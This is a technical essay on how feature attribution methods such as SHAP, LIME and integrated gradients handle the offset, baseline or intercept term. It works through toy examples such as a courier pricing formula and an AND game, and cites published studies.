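# The intercept problem in comparing feature attribution methods: baselines, offsets and what they mean

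## What the offset in an attribution is, and when it counts as unexplained

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining single outputs of machine-learning models. A model takes an input made up of features, such as an applicant's age and income or the pixels of an image, and returns a number, such as a price, a probability or a score for one class of object. An attribution method splits that number among the features. The result, also called a feature attribution, is a list with one entry per feature, positive where the feature pushed the output up and negative where it pushed the output down. Developers use these lists to find bugs. A bank or a hospital may also give one to a customer or a doctor as the reason for a decision. This causes problems because the numbers often do not mean what an outsider would take them to mean, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point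 out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

One number that is easy to misread is not in the list at all. The entries rarely add up to the output. Nearly every method leaves over a constant that it assigns to no feature, and software prints it beside the list under names such as "base value", "baseline" or "intercept". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, call it the offset, which is a good general name because it does not prejudge where the constant came from. With it, every attribution obeys one line of bookkeeping:

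output = offset + sum of the attributions + residual

The residual is whatever the other two terms don't account for, so the equation is always true. It is informative only once someone fixes the offset independently, for instance as the model's output at a particular input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used method SHAP, requires the residual to be zero and calls this local accuracy. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) instead treats a zero residual as an ideal that a reasonable method should reach or at least approximate.

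### Four constants that share a name

A courier's price list is enough to show how the kinds of offset differ. The courier charges 10 per order, 2 per kilometre and 3 per parcel, so the model is f = 10 + 2a + 3b, where a is the distance in kilometres and b is the number of parcels. Delivering one parcel over 4 kilometres costs 21. This formula is easy to understand without an attribution method, so any confusion that arises from applying one must come from the method.

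One candidate for the offset is a baseline output. A baseline is an input, or a distribution of inputs, that represents the absence of the features. The baseline output is the model's output for that input, or its average output over the distribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defend the idea by arguing that people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black image as the baseline for a network that recognises objects. For the courier, the obvious choice is an order of no parcels over no distance, which costs 10. Distance then gets 2 × 4 = 8 and parcels get 3 × 1 = 3. These attributions satisfy completeness, which means they sum exactly to the output minus the baseline output, 21 − 10 = 11.

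SHAP uses an average prediction instead. Lundberg and Lee describe it as the value one would predict without knowing any of the features. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains that the SHAP values of a sample therefore sum to the difference between its output and the average output over the training set. Suppose the courier's average order is 2 parcels over 3 kilometres. The average price is then 22. Distance gets 2 × (4 − 3) = 2, parcels get 3 × (1 − 2) = −3, and 22 + 2 − 3 is again 21. The average is also an input to the calculation, not a result of it. In *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for computing Shapley values in R and Python, it is one of only five arguments the user must set.

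In LIME and related methods, the offset is a fitted constant. These methods fit a surrogate, a simple and usually linear model that imitates the original near one input, and the regression picks the constant along with the slopes. The constant need not equal the model's output at any input the user had in mind. Even in the courier example, where the surrogate fits perfectly, the constant is 10 if the surrogate works in kilometres and parcels, but 22 if it works with on/off switches where "off" means the average value. Textbook notation can hide the constant. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) omits it from LIME's surrogate, while Lundberg and Lee include it.

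The remaining candidate comes from the model's slope. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that nearly all explanation methods rely in some way on linear models being easy to interpret, and the simplest way is to replace the model with its tangent at the input. Gradient times input does this by multiplying each feature's value by the output's slope in that feature. The leftover is the output minus the sum of these products, which is the tangent's value at the zero input. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the tangent coincides with the piece around the input and the leftover is that piece's intercept. The courier's formula has a single piece, with intercept 10.

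So the same order has an offset of 10 or 22 depending on the recipe, and the labels don't make clear which is meant. In breakDown, an R package that Staniak and Biecek (2018) present in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, the "intercept" setting places the origin of the chart at the average prediction. For the courier that would be 22, but a statistician would say the intercept of f is 10. Lundberg and Lee's paper also contains an error on this point. Its formula for linear models measures each feature from its mean but uses the model's own intercept as the constant, which for the courier's order gives 10 + 2 − 3 = 9. The terms add up to the prediction only when all the means are zero. Staniak and Biecek give the correct constant, which is the intercept plus each coefficient times its feature's mean, or 10 + 6 + 6 = 22.

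### One price, two rankings

With the zero order as baseline, distance contributes 8 to the price and the parcel count contributes 3. With the average order as baseline, the parcel count has the larger effect and its contribution is negative, even though the price list hasn't changed.

Both lists are correct. Changing the baseline took 6 away from each feature and added 12 to the offset. The first list explains why the customer pays more than the fixed charge, with 8 for the distance and 3 for the parcel. The second explains why her bill differs from the usual one. The longer trip added 2, and sending one parcel instead of the usual two saved her 3. Koenen and Wright similarly group methods for neural networks by what they aim to divide up, which can be f(x) itself, the difference from the output at a chosen reference input, or the difference from the average prediction. They also warn that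 a feature that looks relevant under one baseline can become irrelevant under another. In the courier example, distance gets 0 if the baseline is 4 kilometres and no parcels.

Sarpong and Commey turn this into a rule for comparisons. A disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline and other settings, such as how they remove a feature. By that rule, the disagreement between (8, 3) and (2, −3) is not informative about the courier's prices. That seems right, though the rule doesn't settle how to interpret the constant that changed.

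### The case for calling it unexplained

The offset could be seen as the part of the output that the method failed to explain, because an attribution is meant to identify which features produced the output and the offset belongs to none of them. On this view, the zero baseline explains 11 of the 21 that the courier charges its customer and leaves the other 10 unexplained.

If the baseline is the order itself, 4 kilometres and one parcel, both attributions are 0 and the offset is 21. Completeness holds exactly, but the explanation is worthless. The same is true of any model and any method that lets the user choose the baseline. Checking the sum therefore does not rule out an empty attribution, and someone who compares methods has good reason to ask how much each of them leaves in the offset.

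In line with this view, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's score is close to zero, because readers can then ignore the baseline and read the attributions as a division of the output itself. They add that completeness matters most when the score is used as a number and not just to pick the top label. Their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums, and someone who pays a premium has an interest in the whole amount.

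### An offset of 22 in an output of 21

The offset can be larger than the output, so it does not behave like a share of it. With the average order as baseline, the offset is 22 and the output is 21. If the offset were the unexplained share, 105 per cent of the price would be unexplained and the features would explain minus 5 per cent of it.

The offset can be larger than the output in real models too. Staniak and Biecek trained a support vector machine to predict the quality of Portuguese red wines from their chemical properties, and explained its prediction for the fifth wine in the data. The prediction was 5.032 and the offset, the model's average prediction, was 5.613. The largest attributions were −0.318 for alcohol, −0.193 for volatile acidity and +0.144 for citric acid, and all the attributions summed to −0.581. The larger offset doesn't indicate an error. The wine scored a little below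 average, and the attributions show which properties lowered its score. With this kind of baseline, the offset is larger than any positive output that is below the average, so this is common.

Dividing the offset by the sum of all the absolute sizes gives an "unexplained" share that cannot exceed 100 per cent, but this share depends on how far an order lies from the average one, not on how well anybody understands the price. For the courier's order, it is 22 / (22 + 2 + 3), or 81 per cent. The average order, 2 parcels over 3 kilometres, costs 22 and both its attributions are 0, so it counts as 100 per cent unexplained. Four parcels delivered next door also cost 22, but the attributions are −6 for distance and +6 for parcels, so the unexplained share drops to 65 per cent.

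Shares also depend on where the output's zero lies. If the courier raises the fixed charge from 10 to 110, distance still accounts for 8 and the parcel for 3 with the zero baseline, but the offset rises from 48 to 91 per cent of the price. This may be acceptable for a price, since a charge of zero is meaningful. But many models return log-odds or a raw class score, and there may be no reason, particularly for a raw score, to measure what needs explaining from zero.

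If a large offset were a defect, one could improve an attribution just by choosing a baseline where the output is zero. The courier's formula illustrates the problem with this.

| Baseline order | Offset | Distance | Parcels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 km, 0 parcels | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 km, 2 parcels (the average) | 22 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 km, 0 parcels | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 km, 1 parcel (the order itself) | 21 | 0 | 0 |
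| −5 km, 0 parcels | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| −2 km, −2 parcels | 0 | 12 | 9 |

Every row sums to 21 with no residual. The last two rows have an offset of zero, but they are the worst attributions because they compare the customer's order with orders that cannot exist. They also disagree with each other. The advice to look for a baseline with near-zero output makes sense where a natural input, such as a black image, happens to have one, but optimising a baseline to reach near-zero output is useless.

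Two attributions can also have the same offset but measure different things. Sarpong and Commey use the product of two features, f = x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. The output is 0 at both baselines, so the two attributions have the same offset and residual, even though they compare the point with different baselines. In the wine example, even the reference is the same. Staniak and Biecek ran Shapley values alongside their own method, breakDown, and both start from an average prediction of 5.61. Sulphates get −0.19 from Shapley values and −0.07 from breakDown, and fixed acidity changes sign, from −0.04 to 0.02. These differences come from the order in which each method fixes the features, and they can't be detected from the offset.

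### When the leftover really is a failure

Some leftover constants are still unexplained. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU unit, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The function equals x below x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. They ask how to explain the output of 1 at x = 2 against the baseline x = 0, where the output is 0.

The function is flat at x = 2, so its slope there is 0 and gradient times input assigns 2 × 0 = 0. The whole output of 1 is left over. That attribution is wrong, because moving the only feature from 0 to 2 moved the output from 0 to 1. It breaks the axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Their method, integrated gradients, multiplies the change in the input by the average slope along the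 straight line from the baseline to the input. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1 and nothing is left over.

The 1 that gradient times input leaves behind can be counted as either offset or residual. If it is counted as the offset, because it is the intercept of the tangent, the residual is zero and the failure is hidden. But gradient times input multiplies the slope by x, or x − 0, so it has a baseline whether or not the user chose one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a review of explanation methods for the earth sciences, notes that methods without an explicit baseline still have one, and that for gradient times input it is the zero input. The output at that baseline is 0. Setting the offset to 0 moves the missing 1 into the residual, which makes the failure visible.

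The second entry is better, and the courier's order shows why it is fair to the method. For that order, gradient times input gives 8 and 3 and leaves 10, which is the price of the zero order. The calculation is the same in both cases, but the tangent's intercept matches the model's output at the baseline only for the courier's order. Running the model once more, at zero, is enough to check whether the two match.

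F also equals 1 at x = 3, so against a baseline of 3, an attribution of 0 with an offset of 1 is correct. The same pair can be wrong against a different baseline, so we can't judge it from the two numbers alone. Whether any of an offset is unexplained therefore depends on the stated baseline. The part of the offset that equals the model's output at that baseline is a reference level, and only the remainder is unexplained.

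F also pulls apart the four constants that the courier's linear formula tends to merge. Let x range evenly from 0 to 2, and explain the output at x = 2 each way:

| What sets the offset | Offset | Attribution of x | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output at the baseline x = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average prediction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Line fitted by least squares | 0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Intercept of the tangent at x = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

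For a curved function, "the mean" can refer to two different baselines. Here, the average prediction is 0.75, while the output at the average input is 1. The fitted line, 0.25 + 0.5x, gives x the same attribution as integrated gradients does, but it overshoots the true output by 0.25, which appears as a residual. A zero residual is useful only when the offset has a meaning of its own, since the tangent leaves no residual and yet gives the least accurate attribution, at least for a reader asking about a baseline of zero.

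Small residuals are common in practice and have ordinary causes. A program cannot evaluate the slope at every point between baseline and input, so it uses a limited number of points, and the residual measures the error of this approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calls are enough for integrated gradients. The flat-function failure is more serious, because by their account it makes gradients concentrate on irrelevant features in real image networks. Mucsányi and colleagues remark that a function that is constant around the input still passes a value to the next layer, which a slope of zero conceals.

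### A reference level, a parameter, a nuisance

If the offset is not in general the unexplained part, it needs another description, and three are in circulation.

The offset in the courier example is best read as a reference level with which the bill is compared. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a study of attribution for regression problems in geoscience, argues that the attribution task is ill-defined without a baseline, even for very simple models. On this view, multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value is correct only for a baseline of zero. An offset of 22 then means "compared with the usual 22", and a customer who reads it that way will not be puzzled by a bill of 21.

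The offset can also be seen as a contribution of the model's parameters. The courier's 10 is a fixed charge that applies to every delivery, and it would be odd to call it unexplained when it is fully accounted for in the price list. Neural networks contain many such numbers, called bias terms, which are learned constants inside the layers that do not depend on the input. This description fits the offset for the zero baseline but not for the average baseline, where only 10 of the 22 is the fixed charge and the other 12 comes from typical distances and parcel counts.

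One can also treat the offset as a nuisance and remove it. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) describes a model, ViaSHAP, that explains its prediction minus a constant, which is chosen during training to keep the prediction error small. The paper's reason is that average feature values may strongly represent the dominant class in imbalanced data, and that an accurate regression model will seldom return 0 for them. Subtracting a constant is harmless if the only aim is to rank the features of one prediction by one method, but it does not make two methods comparable. Removing the offsets 10 and 22 still leaves attributions of (8, 3) and (2, −3), because the baseline also affects the attributions themselves.

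## LIME and SHAP: a fitted intercept and a fixed one

LIME and SHAP can produce different constants even when they take the same input, switch its features off in the same way and fit the same kind of linear formula. Comparing them shows the constant's effect when little else changes.

Both methods describe an input by a row of switches, one per feature. A switch at 1 leaves the feature at its actual value, and a switch at 0 replaces that value with something that stands for the feature's absence. For the courier's order of one parcel over 4 kilometres, with zero as the baseline, the four settings cost 10 (both off), 18 (distance on), 13 (parcel on) and 21 (both on). The methods then fit a surrogate to these outputs:

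g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b_M z_M

Here M is the number of features, z₁ to z_M are the switches, b₁ to b_M are the attributions and b₀ is the offset. The surrogate returns b₀ when every switch is off, so the offset is its estimate of the model's output when all features are absent. When every switch is on, it returns the offset plus the sum of the attributions, so the residual is the surrogate's error at the input being explained.

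### LIME estimates the constant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. In one of their examples, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME treated the words of a post as switches and found that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The method has four steps:

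1. Make many copies of the input, each with a random set of features switched off.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit the surrogate by weighted least squares, usually with a penalty on large slopes or a limit on how many features may have one.

Step 4 does not require the intercept to equal the model's output with every feature off, or the surrogate's output to equal the model's at the input being explained.

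Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe LIME's default settings for images. The features are superpixels, small patches of similar colour, and a switched-off patch is filled with its own average colour. LIME makes 1,000 copies of the image, and each patch has an even chance of staying on. The weight is 1 for the full image, 0.50 for a copy with half its patches on and 0.0003 for a copy with none on. The low weight of the all-off copy matters for the intercept, because b₀ is supposed to describe the model at that copy.

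### Kernel SHAP fixes it

SHAP uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. They are computed from a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. If features are added one at a time, starting from none, each addition changes v by some amount. A feature's Shapley value is the change it causes, averaged over all possible orders. The changes in any one order add up to v(all) − v(none), so the Shapley values do too. Completeness therefore holds with v(none) as the offset.

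This is expensive, because 20 features already have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the same values from a regression. It uses LIME's surrogate but drops the penalty and weights a setting with s features on by

weight(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one or three get 1/4 and sets of two get 1/8. At s = 0 and s = M the denominator is zero, so the empty set and the full set get infinite weight. Any error at either of them would make the total error infinite, so the fit has to be exact at both. The empty set fixes b₀ = v(none), and the full set forces b₀ plus the attributions to equal v(all).

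Lundberg and Lee suggest using the two equations to eliminate two unknowns before the fit, so the program never has to handle an infinite weight. It sets b₀ to v(none), writes one slope as the required total of all the slopes minus the others, and runs an ordinary regression for the rest.

### The AND game

LIME and SHAP agree in the courier's case because the price is a sum, which a linear surrogate can reproduce exactly. They differ once features interact. The simplest example is a model that returns 1 if both of its features are present and 0 otherwise, so the four settings give 0, 0, 0 and 1.

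In each ordering, the first feature adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each feature comes first in half of the orderings, so both Shapley values are 1/2, with an offset of 0 and no residual.

We now fit the surrogate by least squares with equal weight on the four settings. Each slope is the average output with the feature on minus the average with it off, or 1/2 − 0 = 1/2. The surrogate must also equal the average output, 1/4, at the average setting, where both switches are at 1/2, so the intercept is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. At the input, the surrogate returns −1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/4, which leaves a residual of 1/4.

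The attributions are therefore the same as the Shapley values, and only the constant differs. The constant of −1/4 is a compromise that spreads the error evenly, so the surrogate is off by 1/4 in all four settings. It does not correspond to any output of the model, which is never negative.

Raising the weight on the empty and full sets shows how Kernel SHAP brings the intercept to 0. If those two settings have weight W and the single-feature settings have weight 1, the intercept is −1/(2W + 2). It goes from −0.25 at W = 1 to −0.05 at W = 9 and −0.0005 at W = 999. The slopes stay at 1/2, and the residual shrinks in step with the intercept. The error at the single-feature settings grows, because the surrogate approaches 1/2 there while the model returns 0. Kernel SHAP's zero residual thus means that the surrogate is right on the empty and full sets, but it can still be badly wrong at the other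 settings.

Equal weights give the Shapley values for any model with two features, but not in general for models with more. For example, if a model outputs 1 when all three of its features are present and 0 otherwise, the equal-weight slopes are 1/4 each and the Shapley values are 1/3 each.

### Dropping the intercept is different from never fitting one

Even when only the attributions matter, fitting b₀ and then discarding it can give different results from leaving it out of the surrogate. In the AND game, discarding it after the fit leaves attributions of 1/2 for each feature. Leaving it out forces the surrogate through 0 at the empty set, so the slopes must balance the error at the full set against the errors at the single-feature settings. The best fit is then 1/3 for each feature.

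| Fit to the AND game | Offset | Attributions | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel SHAP | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Equal weights, with intercept | −1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Equal weights, intercept dropped afterwards | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Equal weights, no intercept in the fit | 0 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |

The row with the dropped intercept looks as good as Kernel SHAP because the intercept and the residual happened to cancel. With two features and equal sample weights, they always cancel if the output with both features off is 0.

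Leaving out the intercept distorts the weights more when the model has a real constant. In the surrogate for the courier's order, removing the intercept raises the slopes from 8 and 3 to 14.67 and 9.67, because each now includes two thirds of the fixed charge of 10. They total 24.33, more than the customer paid. If the courier charged a flat 10 for everything, a surrogate with no intercept would give distance and parcels 6.67 each, though neither affects the price. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that LIME gives a weight of 0, apart from sampling noise, to a feature the model does not use. With a flat charge, that guarantee fails if the surrogate has no intercept.

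The literature is imprecise about whether LIME's fit includes an intercept. Ribeiro and colleagues write the surrogate as a weighted sum of the switches with no constant, which, taken literally, is the version that gives 1/3. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which describes 26 explanation methods in a common framework, gives a formula for LIME that includes a constant in the fit but returns only the feature coefficients. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) also fits the intercept and discards it, and adds that the formula for the attributions "remains roughly the same" without one. The matrix algebra only loses a column of ones, but the resulting attributions can be as far apart as 8 and 14.67.

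Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) give a better argument for ignoring the intercept in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. They study C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features that adds random noise to the input, weights all the noisy copies equally and fits a linear model without a penalty. They report only the feature weights. They say that centring, which means measuring each feature from its average over the copies, allows this without loss of generality, though their proofs keep the intercept. The AND game supports their claim. If the switches take the values −1/2 and 1/2 instead of 0 and 1, the fitted slopes are 1/2 with or without an intercept.

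But centring also changes what the constant means. C-LIME centres its noisy copies on the input, so the constant that goes with its centred weights is the average output near the input. With little noise and a smooth model, this is almost the same as the output for the input. It is unrelated to the output when features are absent, so it isn't comparable with SHAP's constant.

### What an absent feature becomes

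Kernel SHAP fixes its constant at v(none), but v(none) depends on what replaces a missing feature. Lin and colleagues compare three common ways to replace one. A single baseline supplies one fixed value per feature. The marginal approach draws the missing values from the data, ignoring the values of the present features, and averages the outputs. The conditional approach draws them only from cases that match the present features.

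Suppose the AND model computes the product x₁x₂, and in the data both features are 1 half of the time and both are 0 the other half. The output to explain, at (1, 1), is 1.

| An absent feature becomes | SHAP constant | Attributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (single baseline) | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Its average, 1/2 (single baseline) | 1/4 | 3/8, 3/8 |
| A draw from all the data (marginal) | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
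| A draw from matching cases (conditional) | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |

With a single baseline, the constant is the model's output at that baseline, which is also the reference point for path methods that follow gradients from the baseline to the input. With the marginal and conditional approaches, the constant is the average prediction. Sarpong and Commey note that these two value functions agree only when the features are independent. The two constants are equal even when the features are dependent, because when every feature is absent there is nothing to condition on, and both approaches average the model over the whole data set.

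This assumes that the marginal approach draws all the missing values from the same row of the data. Covert and colleagues list a method, Quantitative Input Influence, that draws each feature separately. Here that would produce pairs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data, and lower the constant from 1/2 to 1/4. "Average prediction" is therefore an incomplete description of the constant without the inputs used in the average.

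As with the wine attributions, two SHAP explanations can share a constant and still disagree. A model that copies its first feature and ignores the second gives the same outputs as the AND model on this data, so its average prediction is also 1/2. The marginal approach gives it attributions of (1/2, 0), while the conditional approach gives (1/4, 1/4) because the second feature determines the first. Lin and colleagues prove that conditional attributions are always equal for two models that agree on all realistic inputs. Whether that is desirable depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone checking whether a model uses a sensitive feature would want the marginal attributions.

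### Reading LIME's intercept

As with a tangent's intercept, only the difference between LIME's intercept and the baseline output, v(none), can count as unexplained. If the surrogate matches the output at the input, this difference has an exact meaning:

b₀ − v(none) = [v(all) − v(none)] − sum of the attributions

The right-hand side is the part of the change in output that the attributions don't account for. If the surrogate doesn't match the model's output at the input, the left-hand side must also include the residual.

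When the model is a sum of separate effects of the switches, the difference is zero. Garreau and Mardaoui prove this for linear image models when the surrogate is fitted to many copies without a penalty. The intercept equals the model's output at the replacement image, in which every patch is off, and the surrogate is exact at the original. The kernel, the rule for weighting copies, does not affect this result. Sarpong and Commey also write LIME's offset as the output at the baseline. This is correct here but wrong for the AND game, where equal weights give an offset of −1/4 and the baseline output is 0.

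Once features interact, the intercept depends on the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights decrease with distance from the input. Applying the default image weights to the AND game gives slopes of 0.999 and an intercept of −0.998, because the all-off setting has so little weight that the surrogate fits the other three almost exactly. Each slope is a reasonable estimate of the effect of removing that one feature, since the output drops from 1 to 0. But the slopes add up to almost 2, while removing both features changes the output by only 1, and the intercept cancels this double counting. The intercept therefore measures a real failure of the attributions to add up, but only relative to the all-off baseline.

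A model from a user study by Lundberg and Lee returns a sickness score of 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, the Shapley values are 1 and 1 with an offset of 0. LIME with equal weights gives the same slopes but an intercept of 2. The slopes add up to the full difference from a healthy patient's score, but a reader who took the intercept for unexplained output would conclude that the method had explained nothing, because the whole score is 2. With LIME's default image weights, the slopes become about −3 each and the intercept about 8, a score that the model never gives. The negative slopes also make sense, because removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5.

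Lundberg and Lee found that people's own explanations matched SHAP much better than the alternatives. However, participants had to divide the model's score among the symptoms, so their attributions had to add up to it. The study is weaker evidence about people who want to know how the score would change if the cough went away.

**Bins.** For tables of numbers, even a linear model can have an intercept that depends on the kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analyse a version of LIME that divides each feature into four bins with equal shares of the data. A switch is on if a copy falls into the same bin as the input and off if it falls into any other. By their formula, the intercept is the model's output when every feature takes its weighted average value outside the input's bin. That average moves with the kernel. Take the model f(x) = x, a feature with a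 standard normal distribution and an input of 1:

| Kernel width | Intercept | Attribution | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very wide | −0.42 | 1.69 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.14 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.72 | −0.08 |

The model has one feature, no constant and no curvature, so it can't cause any of this movement. If the kernel is extremely narrow, only copies in the input's own bin have any weight, and Garreau and von Luxburg warn that the surrogate reduces to a constant. LIME would then assign no importance to any feature.

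Image LIME's intercept describes the image with every patch off, a setting that almost never appears in its samples. Garreau and Mardaoui counted about 60 patches per image in their tests on photographs. If each patch has an even chance of being on, a copy has all of them off about once in 10¹⁸ draws, and nearly every copy has between 18 and 42 patches on. The intercept is therefore an extrapolation far below that range. It also varies between runs, because each run draws different copies. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients settle as the number of copies grows, but their proof requires a number that rises with the seventh power of the number of patches. Repeating LIME with new random draws is a more practical way to see how much of an intercept is noise.

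A penalty on large slopes shifts output into the intercept. In the AND game with one copy of each setting, LIME's default penalty strength of 1, applied only to the slopes, reduces them from 1/2 to 1/4 and raises the intercept from −1/4 to 0. The intercept now equals the true baseline output, but half of the output is missing from the attributions and appears as a residual. With 1,000 copies, the same penalty barely changes the slopes, which are 0.498.

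Limiting the number of features changes LIME's intercept, and using more copies doesn't remove this effect. Ribeiro and colleagues keep only the K most useful features so that a person can read the list. If the courier's customer sees only one feature, LIME keeps distance, and an equal-weight fit gives it 8 with an intercept of 11.5. That intercept is the fixed charge of 10 plus 1.5, which is half the price of the parcel. The other half is in the residual.

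A small intercept doesn't guarantee a small residual either. Garreau and Mardaoui study detectors that return 1 only if every pixel of a shape is bright, which is an AND game over the patches that contain the shape. With a black replacement image and a very wide kernel, LIME gives each of p such patches a coefficient of 1/2^(p−1). These coefficients add up to 1 only for one or two patches, although Garreau and Mardaoui call them an even division of the importance. If the shape covers ten patches, each gets 0.002, where Shapley values would give 0.1. The intercept is −0.009, close to the true baseline output of 0, but the residual is 0.989.

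## Integrated gradients: the output at the baseline

The attributions from integrated gradients add up, apart from numerical error, to the model's output at the input being explained minus its output at a baseline input, which the user picks. The offset is therefore the output at the baseline and, unlike LIME's intercept, is unambiguous. People disagree about which baseline to pick and what the attributions explain for a given baseline.

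### From slopes to a sum

Suppose the courier drops its separate rates and charges 2 per parcel-kilometre on top of the fixed 10, so f = 10 + 2ab. One parcel over 4 kilometres now costs 18. Integrated gradients starts at the baseline, here an order of 0 kilometres and 0 parcels, and moves in a straight line to the customer's order. A fraction α of the way along, the order is 4α kilometres and α parcels.

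Each small step along the line changes the price by the extra distance times the slope in distance, plus the extra parcels times the slope in parcels. All these changes must add up to the difference in price between the two ends. The method adds them up separately for each feature:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and the integral is the average slope in feature i along the line between them. The slope in distance is 2b, which equals 2α on the line and averages 1, so the attribution to distance is 4 × 1 = 4. The slope in parcels is 2a, which equals 8α on the line and averages 4, so the attribution to parcels is 1 × 4 = 4. The two attributions sum to 8, which is the output at the input, 18, minus the output at the baseline, 10.

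A model's constant term has zero gradient, so it adds nothing to the integral. Integrated gradients accounts only for the change in output along the path from the baseline to the input. The model's output at the baseline stays in the offset.

Another path would divide the 8 differently. If the path adds all the kilometres before the parcel, distance gets 0 and the parcel gets 8, because distance without a parcel adds nothing to the price. Sundararajan and colleagues show that every such path satisfies completeness. They prefer the straight line because it is the simplest and gives interchangeable features equal attributions.

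A program approximates the integral by averaging the slope at m points. If it takes the slope at the end of each step, both of the courier's attributions are 4(1 + 1/m). The total is 16 with one step, 8.4 with 20 steps (5 per cent too high) and 8.03 with 300. Cui and Fan (2026) point out in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that with one step and a baseline of zero, the method is gradient times input. Strongly curved models need more steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

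### What the near-zero rule permits

Completeness holds for any baseline, so the advice to choose one with a near-zero score is only about how to read the result. If F(x′) is close to 0, readers can treat the attributions as shares of the whole output.

Sundararajan and colleagues rely on this reading in a chemistry example. Their network predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, and they report that pairs of bonded atoms contribute 46 per cent of the score and all other pairs −3 per cent. Such percentages make sense only if the baseline score is close to zero. If the molecule scored 0.8 and the baseline 0.3, the attributions would add up to 0.5. A contribution of 0.368 would then be 46 per cent of the score but 74 per cent of the attributions' total.

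They don't consider a near-zero score sufficient. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope until it scores zero for "elephant", but with that photograph as the baseline, the attributions for an elephant picture would partly reflect the microscope. They therefore also ask for a baseline with no signal, such as a black image, an image of random noise or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which works with paths other than the straight line, still includes a near-zero score in its definition of a baseline.

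Cui and Fan suggest why the rule seemed to work. Image classifiers usually end in a softmax, a function that turns raw class scores into probabilities that sum to 1 and pushes the low ones towards zero. When there are many classes, an uninformative baseline also gives a near-zero output for each class. With 1,000 classes, each might get 0.001. But with two classes, one of them must get at least 0.5 at every input, so no baseline can satisfy the rule for both. *Carefully choose the baseline* recommends that classifiers use a baseline at which all classes are equally likely. For two classes that means an offset of 0.5, so if the output is 0.9, the feature attributions sum to only 0.4.

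### A detector that finds boxes in the dark

Cui and Fan's main case is DETR, a network that detects objects in images. For each object it returns a class score and the coordinates of a box around it. When they feed it a completely black image, it still returns boxes and class scores.

They argue that when a model predicts a box and a class from an image, people assume a separate zero for each of the three. The natural zero is black for the image, the origin of the coordinate system for the box, and a probability of 0 for the class. A black image doesn't make the model output the other two zeros, and finding an image that does would mean running the network backwards, which they consider almost impossible.

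The box has a further problem that a better search wouldn't solve. A left edge at coordinate 0 means that the box touches the border of the image. This is a valid position and doesn't represent the absence of a box, so there is no reason to want a baseline that produces it.

The remedy is to choose the baseline from the input alone and have the attributions explain only the difference between the current output and the output at that baseline. Any image can be the baseline. A user who wants to know why the detector treats two photographs differently can use one of them as the baseline for the other. The paper's own experiments use a black image.

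Cui and Fan go too far in calling the near-zero rule incorrect. The rule gives the condition under which a reader can ignore the baseline, and DETR does not meet it. Integrated gradients works the same way in either case, and the second half of the remedy applies the completeness equation as written. Their criticism does apply to anyone who picks a baseline such as random noise because its score is low and then presents the result as an explanation of the whole output.

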